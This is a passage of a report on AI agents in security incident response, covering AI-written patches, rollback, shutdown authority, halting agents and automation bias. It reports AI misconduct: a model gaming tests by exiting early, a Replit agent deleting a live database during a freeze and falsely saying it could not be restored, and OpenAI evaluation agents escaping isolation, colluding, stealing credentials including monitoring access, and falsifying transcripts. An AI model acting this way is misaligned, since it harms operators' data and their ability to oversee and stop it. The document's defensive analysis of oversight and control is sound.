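Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents, along with an input that triggered each flaw. Automatic checks tested whether the patched program could be built, whether the known attack still worked and whether the existing tests passed. Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced patches that passed all of these checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. A specialized patching agent passed the checks for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26 of its patches. The two agents used about $340 of model time, but the manual checking took two person-weeks, so a company that budgets only for the model will underestimate the cost of a patch. Both agents ran on a model from early 2025, and current agents may make fewer such mistakes.

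The rejected patches show how a fix can pass its tests and still break a service. Some suppressed the crash but left the defect in place, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but miscoloured the edges of pictures, which the library's tests didn't check. Similarly, a gateway patch that rejects any payment message longer than 200 characters might block the attack and pass every test with an ordinary payment, but then refuse every customer of a hotel chain whose messages include long booking references.

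The share of submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23.3 to 100 per cent across the finalists. The team at 100 per cent ran each patched program on many varied inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, but Zhang and colleagues attribute its score partly to which flaws it happened to patch.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Le (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and added tests by the projects' own developers. Models could stop the known attack at high rates in ideal conditions, but their pass rates on the developers' tests stayed low and improved only marginally with newer models. Some of the patches that failed may be sound repairs, because a patch can fail such a test by fixing the bug differently from the developers. A gateway engineer would still want to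 know about any departure from the original design before deploying the patch.

Tests of ordinary functions are especially poor at catching a fix that leaves the weakness open. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) analysed 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws. On average, the patches scored 0.83 for keeping the program working and 0.25 for fixing the security problem, and just over half used the wrong repair strategy. They succeeded most often on infinite loops, at 45 per cent, and never on input validation. But in DARPA's final, neither the finalists nor the two simpler agents produced a valid patch for seven of the Java flaws, and four of those were infinite loops. A company therefore shouldn't let an agent deploy fixes for a class of flaw just because AI-written patches did well on that class in one benchmark.

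The best way to check a patch is to repeat the attack. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a test in which a patch counted as valid only if the original exploit then failed. The best of 12 models fixed five of 23 Python flaws. The paper also cites a training run in which a model, told to make all the tests pass, learned to end the test program early with a code that signals success. The company should run its tests on a machine that the agent can't change, and someone who hasn't seen the patch should write at least one of them.

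### Evidence on agents that make changes

There is much less evidence about agents that carry out repairs on running services. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, only two systems had permission to change anything, and both used it for mitigation, meaning restoring a service during an outage. One of them, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its tools support and passing the rest to the engineer on call. Its evaluation didn't examine rollback.

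The other, STRATUS, gives most of its agents read-only access and has one make repairs. STRATUS undoes repairs that fail, and its designers set out conditions under which a repair shouldn't leave the service worse off, including that nobody else is changing the system at the same time and that undoing an action restores the earlier state. The first condition would often fail at 03:15, when two engineers may also be working on the gateway, and the second fails once a payment has been sent to the bank.

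The only controlled production evidence in the survey comes from Narya, a system that predates the current agents. Narya predicts virtual machine failures and takes preventive action from a short list, and its developers measured the outcomes over 15 months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to the short list of actions, which made results easy to measure. A company could follow the same approach by first giving an agent one frequent, reversible repair, such as restarting a stuck server.

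Companies report larger gains than this research can confirm. Deborah Donoghue, who runs incident response at the software company Salesforce, writes in *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* that agents cut response time for its common "Severity 2" incidents by about 70 to 80 per cent. The agents prepare the repairs, and staff can start them with one click. The figure comes from Salesforce itself, which gives no comparison group and no count of repairs that failed or had to be repeated. The system also ranks customers for repair by criteria that include their contracts and the revenue at stake. At the payments company, a ranking by revenue would give low priority to the pharmacy that has no other way to take payment, so the head of payments should approve the ranking before an agent uses it.

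### Two agents that damaged production

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data.

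Nobody had approved the deletion, but the agent had working access to the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation is more important because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

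Amazon and the press disagree about the second case. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access.

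Both accounts can be true, because an agent with an engineer's permissions can do anything the engineer can, including things the engineer would never choose to do. Amazon's remedy puts a second person between the agent and the live system, while Replit's keeps the agent away from live data during development. The payments company needs both, since the agent that drafts the login change does not need a key to the live gateway.

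### Staged deployment and rollback

In a staged deployment, engineers put a change on a small part of a service, watch it, and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the gateway runs on 20 servers and handles 200 payments a minute at night. One server with the new login code handles about 10 a minute, or 300 in half an hour. If the change breaks one payment in 100, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will fail in that time. If it breaks one in 1,000, there is about a 75 per cent chance that none will. The officer can approve the next stage after half an hour, but she should know which faults were likely to show up in that time.

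Staging also leaves the weakness open for longer. While one server has the new login page, the other 19 still accept a password alone, and the intruder needs only one of them. Engineers therefore have to protect all 20 in some other way before they start.

If a change goes wrong, rolling it back may cause new damage. Suppose the company copies its payment database at 03:00, deploys the change at 03:15 and discovers at 03:45 that some payments are failing. Restoring the 03:00 copy would erase 45 minutes of records, or about 9,000 payments, although the banks have already approved the successful ones. The 04:00 settlement file would leave out those approved payments, and the merchants wouldn't receive their money on time. Engineers can avoid this by restoring only the old software and keeping the current records, but that works only if the old version can read the records the new one has written.

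Either kind of rollback also brings back the password-only page. If an agent automatically triggers a rollback when payments fail, it could reopen the gateway to the intruder, even though every service measurement would look better afterwards. The rollback plan should state which protection must be in place first, and the program that runs the rollback should check for it.

### Emergency changes and temporary protection

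An ordinary change to the gateway might wait for a weekly review meeting. That is too slow when attackers are exploiting a weakness, but skipping review risks the failures described above. In June 2026 the UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a joint body of financial firms and public authorities, published guidance on this problem. According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, CMORG advises firms to agree emergency repair routes in advance and to use compensating controls (temporary protections) where they can't patch immediately. It also asks them to state in their risk policies how much service availability they will give up for a rapid repair. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) adds that repair times may need to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

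Published figures support the concern about speed. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, reported that in about 32 per cent of the cases it recorded in the first half of 2025, exploitation began on or before the day the flaw was published. That figure excludes the many published flaws with no known exploitation, so it doesn't mean that a third of all flaws need a same-day patch. The law firm CMS cites Verizon's May 2026 finding that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, and that for the first time in 19 years this was more than began with stolen credentials. Publication dates don't matter for the password-only page, because it is the company's own mistake and the intruder may already know about it.

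UK Finance, the banking trade body, warns that patching more often and at greater scale could cause change fatigue, testing constraints and outages. Firms told the FCA that bottlenecks may arise in patch testing, emergency change controls and evidence of closure (proof that a repair has removed the weakness). An agent that writes patches faster doesn't relieve any of these bottlenecks, and may add to the queue of patches waiting to clear them.

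A modest temporary protection that takes minutes to apply can justify days of testing before a company deploys a change. As an invented example, suppose full testing of the login change takes three days, during which there is a 15 per cent chance that an attacker uses the page and causes $1 million of damage. The expected cost of waiting is $150,000. If testing lowers the chance that the change stops payments from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, and a stoppage costs $600,000, testing saves an expected $96,000, so the company should deploy at once. But if engineers first restrict the page to two supervised machines, and this blocks 90 per cent of attacks, the expected cost of waiting falls to $15,000 and the company should finish testing.

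*Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a bulletin from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, recommends protections of this kind, including access restrictions and segmentation. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another. These protections also suit agents better than patches do, because engineers can define them in advance and remove them without changing the software. An agent could restrict access to the page under a written entry and leave the patch to the officer.

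The payments company's emergency route might have these terms:

- The officer or her deputy opens it. An agent can request it but can't open it, because it could then widen its own authority by declaring an emergency.
- One engineer who didn't write the change reviews it, instead of the weekly meeting.
- The repeated attack, the rehearsed rollback and deployment in stages remain compulsory.
- The change goes to the ordinary meeting within a week, and the temporary protection stays until the meeting accepts the change.

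### Removing the intruder's access

Fixing the login page doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The intruder may have created a second account, copied a key that a program uses to reach the gateway, or installed software on another machine. Changing the administrator's password may leave open sessions running, and requiring a phone code won't affect a program that never uses the login page.

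An agent can do much of the search by listing every account created since the first suspicious login, every key the session could read and every machine it contacted. The incident lead decides whether the list is complete enough to act on. A search that finds nothing needs the same caution here as in alert triage.

When to close the intruder's routes is a separate judgment. If engineers close one route, the intruder may notice and use another that they haven't found, but waiting until they know every route gives the intruder longer to do damage. The incident lead can end all suspect access to the gateway immediately, then remove the rest in a single operation when the search is done. Agents can help with that operation by cancelling 40 keys in the same minute, but someone has to check first which of those keys the company's own programs need. An engineer should also copy the laptop's disk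 before anyone wipes it.

### Declaring the service fit to return

A successful command doesn't prove that a service has recovered. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release slowly fills its memory until calls time out. Restarting the service makes it faster for a while, so an agent that checks response times just afterward would report success. Reverting the release removes the cause, but Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable level.

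The head of payments needs evidence from outside the gateway as well. Merchants' systems often resend a payment that gets no answer, so the gateway can look healthy while customers pay twice. An engineer can compare the gateway's records with the banks' and look for payments that appear twice or in only one set. The agent that repaired the gateway shouldn't do this check.

The officer also has a deadline, because the hold on payment routes began soon after 02:10 and ends after six hours unless she renews it. If everyone is busy at 08:10, route changes will start again before anyone has declared them safe, and any change the intruder queued overnight could go through with the rest. The company should keep the expiry, but someone has to ring the officer an hour before the hold ends. She can then renew it, or the head of payments can confirm the waiting changes with the merchants and let them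 through.

The decision can be much simpler for one laptop. Once an engineer has copied the disk, an agent could rebuild the laptop from the company's standard software and reconnect it after confirming that the security program is running. The administrator's account should stay disabled until the incident lead has finished the search.

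## Shutting down production or the AI system itself

The payments company has kept the gateway running because isolating the laptop and holding route changes were enough to limit the danger. If an intruder were already altering payments, somebody would have to decide whether to stop every merchant's sales.

Organizations usually reserve the decision to shut down for a named officer. An intruder might do nothing for an hour, but a shutdown harms customers immediately, even when the alarm is real. The security team also rarely has all the facts. Nelson and colleagues recommend that decisions during an incident take account of operational, safety and reputational risks as well as cybersecurity. At the payments company, that means asking the head of payments about tonight's trade and a lawyer about the merchants' contracts.

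A shutdown can be slow to reverse, or dangerous while it lasts. An engineer can reconnect a gateway in five minutes, but if an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, the metal can solidify in its cells and restarting can take months. A hospital that switches off its records system may leave nurses without their patients' allergy lists.

### Industrial systems that stop without asking

In some industries, safety systems can stop production without anyone's approval, which engineers call a trip. A chemical plant's system may close the feed valves when the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, and a nuclear reactor's system inserts the control rods. An operator would often be too slow, or might hesitate because of a production target.

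Designers often fit three sensors and shut the plant down when any two signal danger. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two give false alarms at once is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to missing a real emergency, so requiring two sensors to agree reduces both false alarms and missed emergencies.

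The gateway has no comparable sensor, because an intruder's presence has to be inferred from logs rather than measured directly like pressure. Three alerts about the administrator's login may all come from one unusual event, so their agreement adds little evidence. The plant's engineers have also established in advance that closing the valves is safer than leaving them open, whereas disconnecting the gateway always hurts someone.

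Even automatic safety shutdowns in industrial plants depend on trustworthy data. In 2008 the Washington Post reported that a software update on an office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia had reset data in a control system. The safety system treated this as a loss of cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. In 2017 the security company FireEye reported that intruders tampering with a plant's safety controllers had shut the plant down, apparently by accident.

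The payments company can still use a trip for a narrow condition. An ordinary program could block the 04:00 settlement file if any bank account in it was changed in the past day without a second person's approval. The program would only have to check a database, not judge whether there is an intruder. A false trip would delay some merchants' money, but all of them could still sell.

### Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover

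Early on 7 May 2021, an employee in the control room of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the US east coast, found a ransom note on a computer. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, later told a Senate committee that the employee notified the operations supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 05:55 and confirmed by 06:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped. The attackers had reached the business network, and the supervisor stopped the pipeline in case they could also reach the systems that run it.

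A supervisor on duty therefore made the decision to stop within about an hour of the discovery, based on a ransom note. Blount made the separate decision to pay the attackers about $4.4 million. A named officer doesn't have to be an executive, and the supervisor could act quickly because he or she already had the authority to stop.

The shutdown took 15 minutes, but Colonial didn't begin a general restart until 12 May. The pipeline normally supplied about 45 per cent of the east coast's fuel, and many filling stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had failed to plan adequately for a manual restart and that this had worsened the effects of the outage.

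Jaguar Land Rover announced on 2 September 2025 that it had shut down its systems to limit the effects of a cyber incident, and that production and sales were severely disrupted. It didn't publicly name whoever made the decision to shut down or describe the evidence behind it. The carmaker began a phased restart of manufacturing on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of such incidents, put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations, including suppliers and dealers. The cost estimate covers the whole incident and doesn't separate the harm done by the attackers from the harm done by the shutdown.

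Nobody can know what the attackers would have done if the pipeline and the factory had kept running, but both took far longer to restart than to shut down. A slow restart raises the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Suppose the payments company's $600,000 estimate for wrongly disconnecting the gateway assumes a four-hour outage. If staff instead need two days to check the gateway before reconnecting it, the cost at the same hourly rate is $7.2 million, and the break-even delay for the officer's approval grows from 33 minutes to nearly seven hours.

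### Who may disconnect and reconnect the gateway

The company can write the authority down in one entry. The details here are illustrative.

| Part | Entry for disconnecting the gateway |
|---|---|
| Officer and deputies | The officer and two deputies; a program rings all three at once, and the first to answer decides |
| Trigger for the call | Route changes continue despite the hold, or the hold itself fails |
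| Partial options | Withhold the settlement file; end all administrator sessions; suspend only the merchants whose bank accounts changed |
| Who carries it out | The gateway engineer, or a separate program if the no-answer default applies |
| Authority to restart | The head of payments, after the incident lead confirms that the intruder's access is gone |
| Review | Every hour while the gateway is down, the officer compares the cost of staying down with the remaining danger |

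Whoever answers first keeps the decision until she explicitly hands it over. Otherwise the officer might wake at 02:40 and order the gateway to stay up while her deputy is having it disconnected. The person who answers also has to prove her identity.

The program that calls the officers should offer partial options before a full shutdown. An officer who is asked only whether to disconnect may choose a full outage when suspending six merchants would be enough. Colonial used a partial option during its restart by running one of its lines under manual control for a limited time.

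Restarting the gateway needs separate authority because the officer who stopped every sale may want to keep it down to justify that decision, or may reconnect it too early under pressure from merchants. The head of payments faces the same pressure, so she also needs the incident lead's confirmation.

### The default when nobody answers

The break-even delay for the gateway was 33 minutes, when the alert was 90 per cent likely to be true and an intruder caused $2,000 of damage a minute. A company might therefore set a timer to disconnect the gateway after 33 minutes without an answer. But by then it has already lost an expected 0.9 × $2,000 × 33, or about $59,000, and it can't recover that money by disconnecting the gateway or by waiting. Only the wait still to come matters. If *w* is the expected further wait in minutes and the other letters keep their earlier meanings, disconnecting now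 is cheaper than waiting for an answer when

*p* × *r* × *w* > *c* × (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose 33 minutes have passed and a deputy messages that she will be at her screen in five minutes. Waiting for her would cost an expected $9,000 and her check would save an expected $60,000, so the company should wait, but the timer would disconnect the gateway. Now suppose that at 02:25, five minutes after the first call, none of the three telephones can be reached and the next qualified person starts work at 06:00. Waiting 215 minutes would cost $387,000, so the company should disconnect the gateway immediately, but the timer would keep it connected.

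Usually nobody knows how much longer someone will take to answer, but the company can wait five minutes and then reconsider. Another five minutes costs $9,000, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an answer in that time is more than $9,000 ÷ $60,000, or 15 per cent. The company can estimate that chance from practice calls. This table uses 100 invented night calls to one officer.

| Minutes without an answer | Calls still unanswered | Answered in the next five minutes | Chance of an answer | Expected saving from waiting | Choice |
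|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | $36,000 | Wait |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 50% | $30,000 | Wait |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | 30% | $18,000 | Wait |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | 7% | $4,300 | Disconnect |

The default applies after 15 minutes here because an officer who hasn't answered by then probably won't. This assumes that the chance of an answer stays low. If a deputy's shift began at minute 25, the company would have to weigh waiting until then against applying the default at minute 15. If two people each leave 14 per cent of calls unanswered after 15 minutes, for unrelated reasons, ringing both at once reduces the chance that neither answers to about 2 per cent. A telephone network failure would affect both of them, so the program should ring through two networks.

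The default doesn't always have to be a shutdown. In the original incident, isolating the laptop reduced the chance of a continuing intrusion to 50 per cent and raised the break-even delay to five hours. When nobody answered at 02:35, the right default was to leave the gateway running, keep the hold and continue ringing.

An attacker who can block the officers' telephones may exploit whichever default the company chooses for unanswered calls. An extortionist benefits if the gateway shuts down when no officer answers, and a thief benefits if it keeps running. The agent could also gain authority by falsely reporting that a call went unanswered. A separate program should therefore make the calls, keep the time and hold the credential for disconnecting the gateway.

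### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated with each other and reached the internet. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

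The next table draws its dates from OpenAI's technical report and the accounts of Hugging Face's response. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July response didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
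| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged | Its security team cut network access; the last recorded agent action was at 14:14 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
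| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials | OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting again |

Hugging Face acted against the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-based triage with connecting the signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later, longer report, adds that several security tools produced signals during the attack but nobody raised the alerts' severity as they should have. Cutting network access may not have been the only reason the attack ended, since METR found that many of the agents' runs had already finished on 12 July.

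OpenAI's on-call staff could advise on whether to stop a run, and its responders could stop one, but its report doesn't identify anyone who had the final decision. After the alert on 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to make the first halts. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a company credential store, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. They also created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI doesn't explain the interval, and METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for these times. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. Neither company blames weekend staffing for the delays, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

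Halting every related system took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that all work involving the model family had stopped. It stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another copy from the family. To halt agents quickly, a company needs a complete list of where they run.

The decision on 27 June, when the responders correctly identified the source but let the run continue, may have mattered more than the delay in July. The scanning may have seemed tolerable because hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its staff didn't understand at the time what the agents' messages and internet access meant for containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)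 describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The people who decided to restart on 7 July apparently didn't know the most important fact from May.

Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* argues that boards should know who has the authority to stop their AI systems. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. His case is a good argument for requiring a person to approve an irreversible attack, but it applies less well to a runaway agent. Petrov prevented a disaster by advising against action, but when the on-call staff advised against action on 27 June, the agents carried on.

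### A default to pause the agent

OpenAI has since made pausing the default. It now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. If notification and review each took the full 30 minutes, an hour could pass before the pause, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

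Pausing is a better default here, according to the formula used for the gateway. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers or products, and pausing an internal test mainly wastes computing time and delays research. Suppose a mistaken pause costs $5,000, a real escape causes $2,000 of damage a minute, and the alert is 10 per cent likely to be true. The break-even delay is (0.9 × $5,000) ÷ (0.1 × $2,000), or about 22 minutes. At 50 per cent, it is two and a half minutes. With these invented figures, staff should pause the run before investigating unless they can settle a weak alert quickly. Pausing an agent that handles customers' payments would cost much more.

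The wording of OpenAI's rule also matters because someone could have called the 27 June alert a false alarm. The alert was true, but the scanning came from a known evaluation. An organization should define a false alarm as an alert about an agent that stayed within its permitted activity. Knowing which agent went outside its permissions is not a reason to let it continue.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and OpenAI improved its detection methods after learning what the agents had done. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

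### Halting an agent by an independent route

Any method of halting an AI agent has to work without the agent's cooperation. If the payments company's defensive agent starts isolating harmless machines, an engineer might tell it to stop, but a faulty or compromised agent may ignore the message. During the July incident, one agent complained on the message board that another group had ignored its requests to pause.

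Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels through which a qualified operator can halt an agent. They also want the halt to reduce the agent's authority without opening a new route for attackers. At the payments company, the engineer on duty could cancel the agent's credentials in the login service or use the network equipment to disconnect its machines. The agent must have no access to either control. Because the agent can disable accounts, the company should also prevent it from disabling the engineer's emergency account, since a mistaken agent could otherwise lock out the only person able to stop it.

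The access that OpenAI's agents gained on 19 July shows why the routes must be independent. An agent with credentials for the monitoring tool might interfere with the evidence that would lead someone to halt it. An agent with administrator control over a group of machines might restart itself after someone stops it. Responders need at least one control outside everything the agent could have reached, such as a switch in a separate account that only people can use.

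An engineer also needs to confirm the halt from outside the agent. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but the engineer shouldn't accept an agent's own log as proof that it has stopped. She can check for network traffic from the agent's machines and for actions under its account.

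Stopping the running programs may not be enough. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. The halt should therefore include cancelling every credential the agent held or could have copied, and closing any shared storage where it left notes. Engineers should preserve that storage before anyone cleans it, because it may contain the best evidence of what happened.

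Any engineer on duty should be able to halt the agent, even though only the officer may disconnect the gateway. Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that each high-risk agent have a named human owner with authority to shut it down. The owner may be asleep when an incident happens, so other people need that authority too. The company can let several people stop the agent but let only the owner restart it.

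If the agent is making poor judgments, the engineer can take away its power to act but let it keep giving advice. If she suspects that an attacker controls it, or if it has acted outside its permissions, she should stop it completely, because its reports could mislead the officer even if it can no longer change anything.

### Replacing a defensive agent

If the AI agent is easy to shut down, an attacker may be able to make it look compromised so that the company switches off its own defence. The company also needs a replacement ready, because without one the engineer on duty may hesitate to stop an agent that is doing harm.

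Existing containment should remain in place after the halt. The laptop stays isolated, but the hold on route changes will expire after six hours, so an engineer has to take over renewing it as soon as the agent stops. She also needs a list of the agent's unfinished actions, taken from the systems it was changing. For example, the agent may have ended a session but not yet disabled the account behind it.

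The ordinary program that already checks the agent's requests can take over the simplest work. It can isolate a laptop whenever the written conditions hold, without a request from any agent. It can't investigate an unfamiliar alert, but it will still catch the most common kind of intrusion the company prepared for.

People have to take over the rest, which may be a lot of work. If each alert took ten minutes to review, the reviews in Canale's simulation would take one hour a day when the system acted on the model's verdicts and nearly 13 hours when people checked everything. The company should decide beforehand which alerts its staff will read first, such as those involving the gateway or an administrator's account, and whom it can call in for help.

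A second AI system can handle some of the investigation if the company has tested it in advance. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. Running the model on the company's own machines also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. noze recommends naming the backup model in the response plan and testing it.

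The backup should use a different model and begin with read-only access. It should work from the original logs and treat the halted agent's notes as evidence that may be false. In July, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol used credentials that other agents had posted, and OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals passed on by others. A replacement that treats the old agent's instructions as its own could repeat the behaviour that led the engineer to halt that agent.

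Before the original agent returns, its owner needs an explanation of the fault from someone who has checked records the agent couldn't alter. She should also ask everyone who worked with the agent in the preceding weeks whether they noticed anything odd. At OpenAI, the people approving the restart didn't know what another team had noticed in May. The agent can then return with new credentials and permission only to advise.

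## Making an officer's approval effective

When an agent can only advise, the officer who decides whether to disconnect the payments company's gateway must be able to tell good advice from bad. Ghanem argues that an approver who lacks the competence, information or time for a decision provides no oversight. The table adapts his tests to the gateway decision.

| What the officer needs | At the payments company | How the company can check |
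|---|---|---|
| Time | She can review the request before the harm occurs | Compare her usual review time with the time available |
| Competence | She can judge a suspected intrusion without the agent | Give her planted cases to solve unaided |
| Evidence | She sees the original records and the agent's uncertainty | Look for missing fields in past requests |
| The option to refuse | Refusing takes one step, as approving does, and brings no penalty | Compare her refusals with the agent's known error rate |
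| A means of intervention | Her order reaches a control that the agent can't block | Time the control in drills |

The effort it takes to refuse can affect an officer's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If the officer can approve with one tap but must write a paragraph to refuse, the company has made approval more likely.

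### Intervention probability

Kang and colleagues turn part of this into a number. Intervention probability is the chance that a qualified person can override an agent within a set time:

*P*(*s*, *t*) = probability of a qualified override within *τ*, given *s* and *t*

Here *s* is the agent's control state, *t* is the time of the incident and *τ* is the time limit. They would estimate it from logs of when staff acknowledged alerts, tests of the override channels, and confirmation that a qualified person was on call.

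Suppose the company makes 40 unannounced test calls. It allows 15 minutes for each, because its no-answer default applies after that. In 34 of the tests, a qualified officer answers and completes an override on a test copy in time, so the estimate is 34 ÷ 40, or 85 per cent. Forty calls leave a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

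(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *q* = 0.85, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent, so the officers might fail to intervene in nearly three incidents out of ten.

Kang and colleagues set a default threshold, which organizations can change: an organization passes on human oversight only if at least 95 per cent of its overrides fall within the limit. The company would have needed 38 successes in its 40 calls and fell short. Even 38 successes would leave a confidence interval of about 83 to 99 per cent for the true success rate.

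The overall success rate can also hide poor results at night. If officers succeeded in all 20 daytime tests but only 14 of 20 at night, the estimate for an alert at 02:10 is 70 per cent, with an interval of about 48 to 85 per cent. The company should test most often during the hours when it expects officers to be hardest to reach.

An officer's quick answer doesn't help if the request comes too late. In another hypothetical case from Kang and colleagues, a clock error during maintenance makes many one-time login codes fail. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack and cancels credentials across the organization. It alerts staff only afterwards, so nobody can intervene in time, however quickly they answer the phone.

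Intervention probability doesn't measure judgment either. An officer who approved every request within a minute could score 100 per cent.

### Automation bias in security and medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The strongest evidence on security staff is Bono's trial, in which analysts who saw the agent's wrong all-clears missed far more malicious emails than analysts working alone. He compared 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with 52 who didn't. Each sorted 25 emails, and Bono had swapped the agent's verdict and explanation on two of them to create one false all-clear and one false alarm. He had told the analysts who saw the verdicts that the agent's all-clears were right 95 per cent of the time, so they had some reason to trust them.

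The result was different for false alarms. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict accepted 54 per cent of them and analysts who didn't accepted 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A request to disconnect the gateway is an alarm, so this is mildly reassuring about the agent's influence. But an officer may still approve a false alarm, since analysts accepted about half of them either way. The trial gives more reason for concern about the agent's advice to leave the gateway running.

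Studies of doctors have found both large and small effects from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

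In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. Time pressure did not change how often this happened but seemed to make the errors larger.

Some of the laboratory evidence may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The effect was weak or absent where experts did tasks like their real work, and several of the studies that found it used paid online participants with little reason to check. But none of these experiments tested engineers woken at night to decide whether to stop a service. Security staff in *From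 Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were more concerned about over-reliance than about AI fabrications, but the paper leaves a comparison of senior and junior analysts under time pressure to future work.

An officer can also reject sound advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors each made 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each one. The next table covers cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the assistant's.

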